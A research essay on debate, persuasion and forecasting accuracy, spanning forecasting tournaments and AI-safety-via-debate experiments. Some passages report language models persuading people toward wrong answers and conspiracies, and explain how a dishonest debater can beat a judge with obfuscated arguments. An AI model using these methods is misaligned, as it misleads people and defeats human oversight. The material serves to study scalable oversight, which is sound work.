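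When hundreds of small groups discuss a question separately, they make different mistakes, which partly cancel out when their answers are averaged. A debate audience of 2,700 people hears the same two teams, so if a speaker misleads them, they all err in the same direction. Organisers could get some of the benefit of small groups by having the audience talk in fives before the final vote, though every group would still have heard the same debate.

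The bigger difference between these experiments and public debates is in what listeners can verify. Trouche and colleagues chose problems whose answers can be proved to others by someone who understands them. Such a proof requires a shared system for deciding what is correct, such as arithmetic, and a person with the ability, time and motivation to explain. Parts of a debate about the future meet these conditions. If a speaker says that an economy growing at 7% a year will double in five years, an opponent can show that it takes about ten, and the audience will probably side with the opponent however confident the first speaker was. But no one can prove in the same way that the economy will keep growing at 7%.

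Debaters also have the wrong incentives, because they want to win, whereas the groups in these experiments wanted to solve the puzzle. Discussion seems to help most when people disagree but have a common interest in getting the answer right, according to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Reasoning and Argumentation*.

So argument should make audiences better at spotting errors of logic and arithmetic, and perhaps a little better at estimates when several people can each contribute a fact. After those corrections, the rest of a forecast is a judgement about how the world works, and listeners still have to decide whose judgement to trust.

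### Persuasion by AI

Language models change the balance between argument and confidence because they can instantly produce a plausible reason for almost anything, at any length. In *Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders*, Schoenegger and colleagues (2025) had people take an online quiz while chatting with a persuader, either a person or the model Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Quiz takers earned money for correct answers, and human persuaders earned money for persuading them. Both kinds of persuader argued for right answers on some questions and wrong answers on others.

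When steering people towards the right answer, the model succeeded about 89% of the time and the humans about 85%. When steering them towards a wrong answer, the model succeeded about 46% of the time and the humans about 35%. Persuasion towards right answers succeeded more often partly because many quiz takers would have chosen those answers anyway. But the model's lead over humans was larger when it argued for wrong answers, and its arguments for them lowered quiz takers' accuracy and earnings. These overall rates combine trivia questions with forecasts of near-term events, so they are better evidence about questions with known answers than about predictions.

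*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg et al., 2025) examined what makes a model persuasive. In three experiments with 76,977 participants, 19 models argued about 707 political issues, and the researchers checked the accuracy of more than 466,000 of the models' claims. Extra training for persuasion raised the models' effect on opinions by as much as 51%, and better instructions by as much as 27%. Tailoring messages to the individual mattered less. The successful methods worked largely by getting models to fill conversations with facts and evidence, and where they increased persuasion, they also tended to reduce the accuracy of the models' claims.

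A model that has to produce many more facts in a few minutes may run out of accurate ones, so this doesn't mean that a false claim persuades better than a true one. The effect on the listener is much the same, because a dense list of specific claims looks like the kind of argument that won over the groups in Trouche's experiments, but nobody can check 20 statistics in the middle of a conversation. The model then persuades by sounding well informed, as the stock adviser did by sounding confident.

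*Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (Costello et al., 2026) tested whether truth has any advantage when the same model argues both sides. In the study, 2,724 Americans discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with GPT-4o, which argued either for or against it. With its safeguards removed, the model raised belief in the theory as effectively as it lowered it, and the standard version gave similar results. Participants also rated the model more favourably when it argued for the theory.

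Telling GPT-4o to use only accurate information made it much worse at promoting conspiracies, and a later conversation that corrected the false claims reversed their effect. Both remedies rely on an established record of what happened. But a model arguing about 2040 could follow that instruction by choosing only true facts about the present that favour its side, and still leave the listener with a badly wrong forecast.

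## What forecasting tournaments show about argument and accuracy

In a forecasting tournament, many people answer the same questions about the future, and organizers score the answers once the outcomes are known. In some tournaments the forecasters also argue with one another, so researchers can compare who persuaded whom with who was right. No debate series keeps the records needed for that comparison.

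### How a tournament differs from a debate

Every tournament question has a deadline and a resolution rule. A typical question might be whether North Korea will test a nuclear device before the end of next year. Forecasters answer with a probability, which they can usually revise as news comes in, and the organisers calculate a Brier score once they know the outcome. After a few dozen questions, each forecaster has a record to compare with everyone else's.

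Many people doubt that a one-off event can have a probability, and Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues (2019) count John Stuart Mill and John Maynard Keynes among the sceptics. Tournaments don't settle that question. Nobody can say whether 70% was the right figure for a single election, but it is easy to check a forecaster's calibration over many events.

Forecasters also have different incentives from debaters, because they gain only by being right, not by persuading an audience. A forecaster competing for a prize may even do better by withholding a good argument, because rivals who hear it will improve their own forecasts. Organisers who want forecasters to share arguments therefore have to reward this separately, for example by scoring teams jointly or paying for useful explanations.

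### Experts, thinking styles and fame

The psychologist Philip Tetlock began collecting forecasts from political experts in the 1980s. By 2003, his Expert Political Judgment project had collected about 82,000 probability estimates from 284 people who commented or advised on politics and economics for a living. Many questions had three possible outcomes, such as a quantity rising, falling or staying about the same, which let Tetlock compare the experts with simple forecasting rules.

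Looking back on the project's results in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2023) report that experts forecasting in their own field struggled to do better than experts from other fields. When forecasting the economy and changes of leader or policy, they also had trouble beating a simple rule that extrapolated from past frequencies. Reviewers often exaggerated this into a claim, which the project's results did not support, that experts do no better than chimpanzees throwing darts.

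Accuracy depended more on how experts thought than on their credentials. Using Isaiah Berlin's terms, Tetlock called experts who explained most events with one big idea "hedgehogs" and those who drew on many ideas and often added caveats "foxes". Foxes forecast better, and hedgehogs did especially badly on long-range questions in their own field. Experts whom the media sought out were also more overconfident than their lesser-known colleagues. Fame may encourage overconfidence, or journalists may prefer people who tell a simple story without caveats, much as the students in Price's experiments preferred the bolder stock adviser.

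Organisers who invite well-known people to defend a bold motion will probably get more hedgehogs than they would by choosing experts at random. This applies to both teams, so neither side gains an advantage, but the audience may be choosing between two overconfident forecasts when the best forecast lies somewhere between them.

### Teams and individuals

From 2011 to 2015, IARPA, an agency that funds research for the American intelligence services, ran a forecasting tournament with nearly 500 questions about world events. According to *Forecasting tournaments* (2014), the winner was the Good Judgment Project, which Tetlock led with the psychologist Barbara Mellers. The project's method of combining forecasts was on the right side of 50% for 86.2% of its daily forecasts. It beat the other research teams by 40% and the simple average of a control group of untrained people working alone by 60%.

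The 86.2% figure is not comparable to the swing winner's two out of nine because it counts daily forecasts. A question open for 100 days contributes 100 of them, including those from the last few days, when the answer is often obvious.

The project randomly assigned volunteers to work alone or in online teams. In *Superforecasting*, Tetlock and the journalist Dan Gardner report that teams were on average 23% more accurate than individuals in the first year. Because the assignment was random, this is good evidence that teamwork helped. Team members argued about their forecasts, but they also shared articles, divided up the research and prompted one another to update old forecasts. They had a common interest in accuracy and no side to defend, so they were more like the puzzle-solving groups in Trouche's experiments than like debaters.

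People can also pool what they know without arguing. Tetlock and Gardner report that prediction markets, where people bet on outcomes without having to explain why, beat ordinary teams by about 20%. Teams of "superforecasters", the project's name for its most accurate 2%, beat the markets by 15% to 30%. Their lead over the markets could reflect better discussion, but superforecasters were also better forecasters than the traders to begin with.

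### What forecasters write

Forecasters in many tournaments explain their answers in writing, so researchers can look for signs of accuracy in the text. In 2022, Karvetski and colleagues studied explanations from several tournaments and found that the best forecasters more often weighed conflicting considerations and compared the event with similar past cases. In 2020, Zong, Ritter and Hovy measured features such as uncertainty, readability and emotion in explanations from a public forecasting site and from financial analysts. They found that a program could predict a forecaster's skill from language alone.

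This research checks predictions against what happened, whereas the programs that predicted the winners of Intelligence Squared debates were trained on votes. The habits it associates with accuracy are awkward in a public debate. A debater who says that similar predictions have come true one time in five, and then explains why this one might be more or less likely, gives opponents plenty to quote, even if listeners don't mind the probability itself.

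These habits are also easy to imitate. If judges rewarded speakers for mentioning past cases, speakers would mention more of them, choosing the ones that suited their side. *Improving judgments of existential risk* (2022) suggests testing how well forecasters can predict one another's judgements, including which explanations other forecasters will find insightful. This would identify people who know what impresses good forecasters. That is more useful than knowing what impresses a general audience, but people who know it can still be wrong.

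### A tournament that paid people to persuade

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) came closest to combining a debate with a tournament. From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 80 superforecasters and 89 experts about threats to humanity from AI, nuclear weapons, disease and climate change. Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, describes the design in the interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024).

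The forecasters first answered alone. They then joined teams made up only of superforecasters or only of experts, and revised their answers. In the third stage the organisers merged these teams so that the two groups had to engage with each other, and in the fourth each team looked at the other teams' forecasts. The participants wrote more than five million words of explanation. Teammates voted on whose comments and explanations were most useful, and the winners received cash prizes. The institute also set money aside to reward accurate short-run forecasts in 2024 and 2030, so participants had reasons to be both persuasive and accurate.

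The widest disagreement was over AI. The table shows the median probability that each group gave to AI causing human extinction by 2100.

| | First stage | End of the tournament |
|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 6% | 3% |
| Superforecasters | 0.5% | 0.38% |

The gap between the experts' and the superforecasters' figures shrank from 5.5 percentage points to 2.6, but the experts' figure was still about eight times as high, down from twelve times at the start. The superforecasters moved away from the experts, so only the experts could have been persuaded. Karger calls persuasion "largely a wash" overall and adds that news about AI safety during those months may have reassured the experts.

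Dropouts could also explain part of the change. A reader's comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* gives dropout rates of 19% for superforecasters and 51% for experts. If the first-stage median includes the experts who later quit, and the more worried experts were more likely to quit, the median would have fallen even if nobody had changed their mind. The vote totals at Jane Street could also have changed because people left.

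The two groups did agree about natural dangers such as asteroids, both putting the chance of extinction by 2100 at about 0.004%. The geological record gives both groups a similar starting point on asteroids, but AI has no comparable record.

In some of the arguments Karger describes, an expert might cite the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate of a risk, and a superforecaster would reply that this was only one philosopher's opinion, after which neither made progress. On other questions, some forecasters updated their estimates when someone pointed out a fact they had forgotten. This matches the laboratory experiments, in which arguments worked best when listeners could check them for themselves.

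In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) conclude that neither side substantially changed the other's views. They suspect that people look for evidence to confirm their views when events are unlikely to embarrass them. Consistent with this, the participants most worried about AI gave extreme long-range forecasts but not extreme short-range ones. These participants also overestimated how worried other people were.

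Participants who commented on the institute's announcement gave more ordinary reasons. One said replies often took more than a week, by which time the original question had faded from memory. This participant also felt no connection to a team of a dozen mostly anonymous usernames. Another doubted that written comments suited such complicated subjects and had wanted to set up calls.

The institute's next project addresses some of these complaints. It brought together 22 people from opposite ends of the argument about AI, who each spent perhaps 50 to 100 hours on it. The worried group put the risk of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at about 25%, and the sceptics put it at about 0.1%. Karger thinks they understood each other's arguments by the end, but their forecasts had barely converged.

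The participants also searched for questions that would resolve by 2030 and bring their estimates closer together. They expected the best one to narrow the 25-point gap between them by only about one point. The sceptics said their estimate would rise from 0.1% to 1% if independent testers concluded that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. But they saw only about a 1% chance of this happening by 2030, so they didn't expect their estimate to change.

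Some of the disagreement was about timing. The sceptics gave a 30% chance to a set of very bad outcomes from AI, including extinction, within the next thousand years, and the worried group gave 40%. Many of these sceptics could reasonably have voted for the 2023 Munk motion that AI poses an existential threat, because the motion specified no time frame.

### How much depends on the question

The institute also surveyed several hundred members of the public, whose median estimate was a 2% chance of extinction from AI by 2100. When it asked the same people again after showing them the probabilities of various rare events, such as dying from a lightning strike, the median fell to one in 30 million.

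That is a 600,000-fold drop, whereas four months of argument only halved the experts' estimate. The lower figure isn't necessarily better. When the researchers removed the rarest events from the list, several people chose the lowest probability left, perhaps to mean "very unlikely". Experts and superforecasters are more used to small probabilities, so they might shift less, but nobody has tried the same comparison on them.

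One critic, in *The promises and pitfalls of long term forecasting*, thinks the tournament's long-range answers are more like opinion polls than forecasts. The public survey gives this view some support. Asking a debate audience for percentages would avoid several problems with yes-or-no votes, but on a motion about a remote danger, the wording of the question could easily affect the answers more than the speeches do.

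### Who was right about the near term

By 2025, events had settled 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that both groups underestimated progress in AI, the superforecasters by more. The table gives the probability each group assigned to what happened.

| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| AI's score on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 21.4% | 9.3% |
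| AI's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test in many subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
| AI's score on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

All four events depend largely on how fast language models improved, so they are closer to a single piece of evidence than to four independent ones. The average probabilities, 24.6% and 9.7%, favour the experts' view by about 2.5 to 1. Multiplying the probabilities as if the events were independent would favour it by about 65 to 1.

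The superforecasters did better on climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, compared with median forecasts of $4.50 from the superforecasters and $3.50 from the experts. Plants that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million. The experts had expected faster progress than the superforecasters in both AI and climate technology, but they were right only about AI.

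Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Both were much more accurate than members of the public, but individual forecasters did not beat the simple rules of predicting no change or extending the current trend. Many of the questions were about rare events or slow trends, for which such rules work well. The median of everyone's forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's, and this improvement did not depend on forecasters persuading each other.

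The group that was closer to the truth apparently did little to persuade the other. Experts and superforecasters worked in mixed teams, but the superforecasters still gave the AI results less than half the probability that the experts did. On climate technology, the superforecasters likewise failed to bring the experts down to their figures. Two subjects are not enough to establish a pattern. Since participants recorded forecasts at every stage, researchers could test whether people moved more towards teammates who later proved right than towards those who proved wrong.

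The institute had hoped that near-term accuracy would show whose long-range views to trust. But the correlations between accuracy on the settled questions and estimates of the various risks by 2100 were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. Karger had anticipated this, because people who disagreed strongly about 2100 often gave similar forecasts for the next few years. A steady trend and the early part of an exponential one can look almost the same. The next large group of questions will resolve in 2030.

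### Paying forecasters to predict one another

When the outcome won't be known in time to score a forecast, organisers can score it against other people's forecasts. Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, propose dividing accurate forecasters into two separate groups and paying each person according to how close they come to the other group's median. If each group expects the other to work hard and report honestly, its members can best match that median by doing the same.

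Forecasters who are rewarded for agreeing with each other may all settle on the same lazy answer. Suppose Anna, Bob and Charlie must estimate how many people pandemics will kill in the next century, and each wins a prize only if all three agree. They could all answer zero, all copy 100 million from a quick search, or all build a careful model and arrive at 500 million. In each case, none of them would gain by changing their answer alone. But if Bob and Charlie know that Anna always does the careful work, they have to do it too to win the prize.

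Karger and colleagues also give a more general model. A forecaster who answers *f* has the payoff

−α(*f* − θ)² − π(*f* − *m*)² − cost of effort

where θ is the truth, *m* is the average of the other forecasts, α is how much the forecaster cares about being right and π is the size of the prize for matching the others. The best answer is an average of the forecaster's own estimate of the truth and the expected value of *m*, weighted by α and π. If everyone's evidence is unbiased, the two are the same and honesty pays. If a forecaster believes that a risk is 10% but expects the others to say 4%, the best answer is 7% when α and π are equal, and 5.5% when π is three times as large. A bigger prize buys more effort, but also more conformity.

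Like an audience vote, reciprocal scoring relies on other people's opinions and doesn't require a known outcome. The main difference is that a debater can win by changing the audience's minds, whereas a forecaster under reciprocal scoring never speaks to the other group, so charm and a confident voice don't help. This also makes the method attractive for supervising AI on questions without an answer key. But if both groups share a mistake, the method rewards them for it, just as an audience can reward a speaker for repeating a popular error.

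In the first test, 1,284 people made forecasts in early June 2021 about ten quantities on 30 June, such as the price of oil and the temperature in New York. The researchers promised one group prizes for accuracy and another group prizes for matching a panel of superforecasters, a method called reciprocal scoring. A control group had no incentive to be accurate. The median scores on the main measure, where lower is better, were −0.53 for the accuracy group, −0.52 for the reciprocal group and −0.34 for the control group. The accuracy group did slightly better than the reciprocal group on a second measure, which also scored the range of outcomes that people thought possible.

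This is encouraging, but the panel in that experiment consisted of superforecasters who expected events to settle the same questions within weeks and who could win prizes for being right. On a question about 2100, the panel would not expect its forecasts to be checked against the outcome. The experiment, which tested whether people can make useful forecasts by trying to match a good panel's, didn't test whether the panel stays good without that check.

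A second study, in August 2020, used reciprocal scoring on questions that nobody could settle. Two teams of about a dozen proven forecasters estimated how many American deaths from Covid-19 each of 13 policies or combinations of policies would prevent. The teams did not communicate, but they ranked the policies in much the same order, with a correlation of 0.83. Later research supported some of the rankings, such as the low ranking of a ban on gatherings of more than 50 people. It gave less support to ranking a three-week stay-at-home order as the most effective single policy, although the studies defined such orders differently.

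The forecasters also estimated total deaths, and those estimates could be checked against the reported numbers. Their median forecast was 280,000 for 2020 and about 110,000 for 2021. The United States reported just under 379,000 in 2020 and nearly 317,000 for 2021 by late September. Two teams can therefore agree closely about the effects of policies while the forecasters as a whole badly underestimate the number of deaths.

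Of the 19 forecasters who completed a survey afterwards, 12 said they had always reported exactly what they believed. The other seven said their reports sometimes differed from their beliefs, by about 15% on average. Forecasters could also cheat by coordinating with a friend in the other group, or ignore information they think the other group lacks. The second problem shrinks as groups get larger. If each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of finding an obscure article, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%.

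The XPT used a version of this method for its long-range questions, in which participants predicted what the superforecasters and the experts would say. Those who predicted this most accurately tended to give lower estimates of every risk. That may be because they reasoned better, but people who hold common views may also find it easier to guess what others think.

### How accuracy falls with distance

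Few long-range forecasts from the past are precise enough to score, a problem that Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* describes in detail. Some forecasts from Tetlock's old project are an exception. In 1988 and 1997, he asked a small number of forecasters about events 5, 10 and 25 years ahead, and all of those questions had resolved by 2022. The questions in both years were about which countries would openly become nuclear powers, and those in 1997 were also about which borders would change or which regions would secede.

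Tetlock and his colleagues chose things that change slowly, because nobody could be expected to name the American president 25 years in advance. The table shows average Brier scores across the three horizons. For comparison, it also shows the score a forecaster would get by giving every event the same probability, equal to the share of events that eventually happened.

| Forecasters | Same probability for every event | Actual score | Improvement |
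|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons, specialists | 0.078 | 0.034 | 56% |
| Nuclear weapons, others | 0.076 | 0.057 | 25% |
| Borders, specialists | 0.128 | 0.097 | 24% |
| Borders, others | 0.128 | 0.092 | 28% |

Every group did better than a constant forecast set to the rate at which events actually happened, which the forecasters could not have known. Specialist knowledge improved forecasts about nuclear weapons but not about borders. Accuracy also fell more for borders over longer horizons. Moving from 5 years to 25 raised the average Brier score (lower is better) by about 0.04 for nuclear weapons and 0.10 for borders.

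*Exploring the limits on Meliorism* also reports how often forecasters gave a higher probability to a randomly chosen event that happened than to one that didn't. In 25-year forecasts about nuclear weapons, specialists did so 97% of the time and others 89%. The specialists' advantage on this topic grew the further ahead they forecast. For borders, even the five-year forecasts reached only 86%.

These results are better than a sceptic would expect, but they rest on little data. Only 13 people took part in 1988 and 34 in 1997, and the nuclear results depend on three countries: India, Pakistan and North Korea. Tetlock and colleagues also considered how different events would have changed the results. The specialists' advantage would have grown if Iran had acquired a bomb before 2022, but a nuclear war would have eliminated it.

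Forecasters in the study also had to consider how risk accumulates. If the yearly chance of an event is *f* and each year is independent, the chance that it happens at least once in *T* years is 1 − (1 − *f*)ᵀ. A 1% chance each year becomes 63% over a century. People usually underestimate how quickly risk adds up, so debaters can truthfully make the same danger seem smaller by quoting the yearly figure or larger by quoting the figure for the century.

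### AI forecasters

AI models now compete with the best human forecasters on short-range questions. In October 2025, superforecasters still led ForecastBench, a continuing comparison run by the Forecasting Research Institute, with a Brier score of about 0.08 against about 0.10 for the best model. The trend then suggested that models would catch up around November 2026. Models have improved a great deal since, so any remaining human lead is probably small. Training on forecasting questions has also made a small model, with 8 billion parameters, competitive with much larger commercial ones.

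AI can also write the questions. One automated process turned 2,500 texts and topics into 1,499 distinct questions, each with criteria for deciding the answer. Debate organisers could use such a process to find enough predictive motions to test properly whether swing winners tend to be right. However, most of those motions would have to resolve within months, and in the XPT, forecasters' accuracy over a few years did not indicate whose forecasts for 2100 to believe.

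## Experiments in which people judge debates between AI systems

In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, proposed debate as a way for people to supervise AI systems that know more than their supervisors. In their paper, *AI safety via debate*, a person asks a question, two AI systems argue for different answers, and the person decides which is right. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) defines this as a zero-sum game, in which one system's gain is the other's loss. If developers train the systems by rewarding the winner, the systems will learn to argue in whatever way wins. AI debate therefore works only if true answers are easier to defend than false ones, and audience votes are informative only under the same condition. Researchers can test this more directly with AI systems than with public debates, because they can choose questions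 with known answers and hold hundreds of debates.

### Why a weaker judge might be enough

A debate can narrow a hard question until the judge can answer it. Suppose two AI systems disagree about whether a 500-page contract lets a company cancel an order. One cites clause 12, which permits cancellation, and the other cites clause 40, which makes an exception for orders of this kind. The judge has to read only those two clauses, and can assume that the first system would have mentioned any clause that overrode the exception. That assumption is safe only if both systems can find the relevant clauses.

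Irving, Christiano and Amodei tested debate on images of handwritten digits. The judge, a simple program, received only six pixels of each image. It identified 59.4% of the digits from random pixels and 88.9% from pixels that the debaters picked. The debaters could not alter the pixels, so all the information the judge received was true.

The central premise of "AI Safety via Debate" is that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. A liar has to keep a false story consistent, while the opponent needs to find only one flaw. The paper leaves open whether people would judge well enough for this to work.

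The premise can fail even when the honest debater is as capable as the dishonest one. Suppose one system claims that a drug is safe and supports this with a calculation of 100 steps, one of which is wrong. Its opponent has good reason to think the drug is harmful, and therefore that the calculation contains an error, but cannot find it. The dishonest system doesn't need to know where the error is either. If the opponent challenges a step at random, that step will be sound 99 times out of 100, and the judge will probably believe the false claim. Researchers call this the obfuscated-arguments problem.

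*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) proposes a form of debate in which the opponent doesn't have to find the error. One system breaks its argument into smaller claims, and the opponent estimates the probability that each is right. In the drug example, the opponent could give each of the 100 steps a 99% chance of being right. If errors are independent, the whole calculation has only a 37% chance of being right (0.99¹⁰⁰). At 99.9% per step, that chance would be 90%. Few judges could tell 99% from 99.9%, and the method's guarantee covers only arguments whose conclusions don't depend on such small differences.

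In *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) improve the method for problems that break down in this stable way. They also prove that no other method can do better on these problems if it uses human judgements only as answers to queries. The drug calculation is not one of these problems, and neither are many forecasts that multiply a long series of uncertain steps.

### Hidden texts and verified quotations

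Most of the early experiments used QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about long texts. Only the debaters had read the text, a simple way to imitate an AI that knows more than its supervisor. In two studies from 2022, Alicia Parrish and colleagues had people write arguments for a right and a wrong answer, first in one round and then in two. Neither version made judges significantly more accurate, although excerpts selected from the text did help in the first study.

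Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, allowed longer exchanges. The judge could question the debaters, gave a probability for each answer on every turn, and lost points for prolonging the debate. When a debater quoted the hidden text, software highlighted the words that matched it exactly, so the judge knew they were genuine. The researchers compared debate with consultancy, in which one adviser argues for a single answer, right or wrong, and the judge questions the adviser before deciding. With human debaters, judges were right in 84% of debates, compared with 74% of consultancies.

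*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used language models as the debaters but kept the hidden text and the verified quotations. Human judges were right 88% of the time, compared with 60% without help, and AI judges were right 76% of the time, compared with 48%. Making the debaters more persuasive made the judges more accurate, as the premise predicts.

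These gains may come as much from the quotations as from the arguments. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) points out that the advantage weakens when judges can read the text, which suggests that debaters help partly by finding the right passage. In 2024, Zachary Kenton and colleagues tested AI judges on a wider range of tasks, including mathematics, coding and logic. When no information was hidden from the judges, those who saw a debate did not consistently do better than those who answered without help.

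Consultancy can also be an unfairly weak comparison. In most of these experiments, the researchers assign the consultant the wrong answer half the time, so a judge who always trusts the consultant is right only half the time. Real advisers would usually argue for the answer they thought was right.

### Claims about Covid-19

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, studied people who already held strong views. From 650 candidates, they recruited 34 people with mainstream beliefs about Covid-19 and 34 sceptics. The participants judged 121 claims that experts had checked against scientific papers. One claim was that homemade cloth masks block fewer airborne bacteria and viruses than surgical masks do. In each session, a participant judged a claim, discussed it for three rounds with one AI adviser or two opposed ones, and then judged it again.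 There were 448 sessions with one adviser and 448 with two. All the advisers were copies of GPT-4o, which cited sources and took questions.

| Judges | Accuracy before and after debate | Accuracy before and after consultancy | Debate's lead afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% | 10 points |
| Mainstream | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% | 15.2 points |
| Sceptical | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% | 4.7 points (*p* = 0.2) |

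Debate helped mainstream judges and sceptics equally, by about seven points. According to the paper's summary, it helped mainstream judges most, by 15.2%, but that figure is debate's lead over consultancy. The lead was larger among mainstream judges because consultancy made their judgments worse and sceptics' judgments somewhat better.

The session counts show that a single adviser easily misled people. Judges ended up agreeing with the consultant in 84% of the sessions where it was right and 63% of those where it was wrong, so a judge's agreement is only weak evidence that the consultant was right (a likelihood ratio of about 1.3). When the consultant argued against judges who began with the right answer, mainstream judges kept that answer only 39.5% of the time, compared with 60.9% for sceptics.

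Debate also improved the judges' confidence ratings. Treated as probabilities, the ratings had a Brier score of 0.231 after debate and 0.335 after consultancy, where lower is better. Answering 50% every time would have scored 0.25. Judges did worse than that after consultancy and only slightly better after debate, because many were still overconfident.

In the same study, AI judges with human-like personas were 78.5% accurate, which was higher than both the human judges and the 69.8% for AI judges without personas. However, the AI judges' training data may have included the relevant research, so their scores don't show how accurate they would be on new questions.

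### Correcting mistaken beliefs

In a larger study from October 2026, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues), people judged debates using only the debaters' arguments and their own general knowledge, without a hidden text or verified quotations. The debates covered ten scientific and technological developments that few people know much about. Each development had ten pairs of statements, and each pair contained one true statement and one false one.

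About half of the participants started with a false general belief about their topic. For example, someone who thinks supersonic airliners never existed is likely to believe that US policy in the 1970s only encouraged exploratory research, when it actually restricted an existing market. Each participant chose between two such statements, read a single debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again.

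In the debate group, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% (*p* = .028). In the consultancy group, it fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change well within chance. The debate percentages fit a group of 92 people, of whom 38 were right at first and 53 afterwards. The improvement is clear, but the final score is still low, since 92 people guessing by coin toss would get at least 53 right about 9% of the time.

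The debate group also began well below 50%. If some of its members had guessed and been unlucky, a second guess would bring them back towards 50% even if the debate had no effect. Another group, who read a debate before discussing it with other people, rose from 52.0% to 63.0%. That gain was not significant after correction for multiple tests (*p* = .118), but it makes luck a less convincing explanation for the debate group's result.

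A third group read a debate on one aspect of a topic and then answered a question about another aspect. In the supersonic example, they might read about US policy and then say whether an accident in 2000 involved a commercial flight or a test flight. Their accuracy rose from 50.6% before the debate to 58.4% after it. Carro and colleagues describe this as a benefit that carries over to related questions, but the result neither establishes nor rules out such a benefit. Its *p*-value is 1.0, partly because of the correction for multiple tests, and the 95% confidence interval for the final accuracy runs from 49% to 67%.

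Combining judges' votes helped more than having the judges talk to each other. When the researchers combined several people's votes, weighted by confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it (*p* = .028). Among people who discussed the debate in small groups, accuracy went from 63.0% to 62.2%. In the puzzle experiments of Trouche and colleagues, discussion spread the right answer because anyone who had found it could prove it to the others, whereas nobody in the groups discussing the debate could prove what US aviation policy had been fifty years earlier.

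Confidence was a useful signal in this study, as 74% of the answers people gave with at least 75% confidence after a debate were right, compared with 61% of all answers. One weakness is the answer key, because the researchers wrote the statements and no outside experts checked them.

### Why most of the AI judges did not improve

Carro and colleagues also had weaker AI models judge the same debates. Some judges received no special instructions, while others were prompted to hold either a true or a false general belief about the topic. The table gives accuracy before and after debate, and asterisks mark statistically significant changes.

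| AI judge | No assigned belief | Assigned belief |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% → 90.4%* | 51.5% → 52.5% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% → 84.9% | 53.8% → 60.9%* |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% → 91.3% | 50.3% → 60.1%* |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% → 96.0% | 52.5% → 53.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% → 79.0% | 52.3% → 50.8% |

The paper's title is a little too broad, since three of the ten results are significant gains. Small open models did worse. Without an assigned belief, all three tested lost accuracy, with Gemma-3-4B falling from 72.3% to 47.5%.

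Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it supplies information the judge lacks. Most of the facts were probably in the large models' training data, so these models started with high scores and had little to learn. But those assigned a false belief started out wrong because they were instructed to hold it. Their prompt told them to answer from the assigned point of view but to revise it if the debate gave strong enough reasons, and a model could reasonably treat staying in character as part of the task. The accuracy of Claude Sonnet 4 copies with a false belief fell from 13.1% to 8.1% after they read the debate.

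The gap in ability between judge and debater may also matter. Claude Sonnet 4 may have been too close in ability to the debaters to learn from them, and the small models may have been too weak to follow the arguments. Carro and colleagues acknowledge that this is a guess, because they did not vary the gap separately from other differences between the models.

When three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 judged together and had to reach a consensus, accuracy fell from 49.0% to 44.0%, mostly because judges with the right answer switched to match the others. In panels of seven judges drawn from five different models, discussion raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3%. Those judges also had different personas, so it is unclear which kind of variety helped.

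### Debaters who argue against their own beliefs

A debater who defends a false answer may believe it is true, and so may not be lying. In an earlier study, *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) measured what four models believed about moral dilemmas and other contested questions. They kept the 145 questions on which no model changed its answer when they reworded the question. The models then debated both sides in front of an AI judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku.

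All four models won more often when they argued for what they believed. But a different model, GPT-5-chat, compared individual arguments without knowing which side the debater favoured, and it rated those that went against the debater's beliefs as clearer and more relevant. These arguments also cited more evidence and attacked the opponent more. A judge who rewards polish could therefore favour arguments that the debater doesn't believe.

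Carro and colleagues see the win rates as support for the premise that lying is harder than refuting a lie. The win rates could also be explained by beliefs that the judge and the debaters had in common. In the debates where both sides spoke simultaneously, the judge chose the same side of a question about 85% of the time, whichever models were arguing. If the judge shared most of the debaters' beliefs, as models with similar training may well do, debaters would win more often when arguing for those beliefs, even if sincerity made no difference to how well they argued. The questions have no answer key, so the study cannot show whether the winning side was right.

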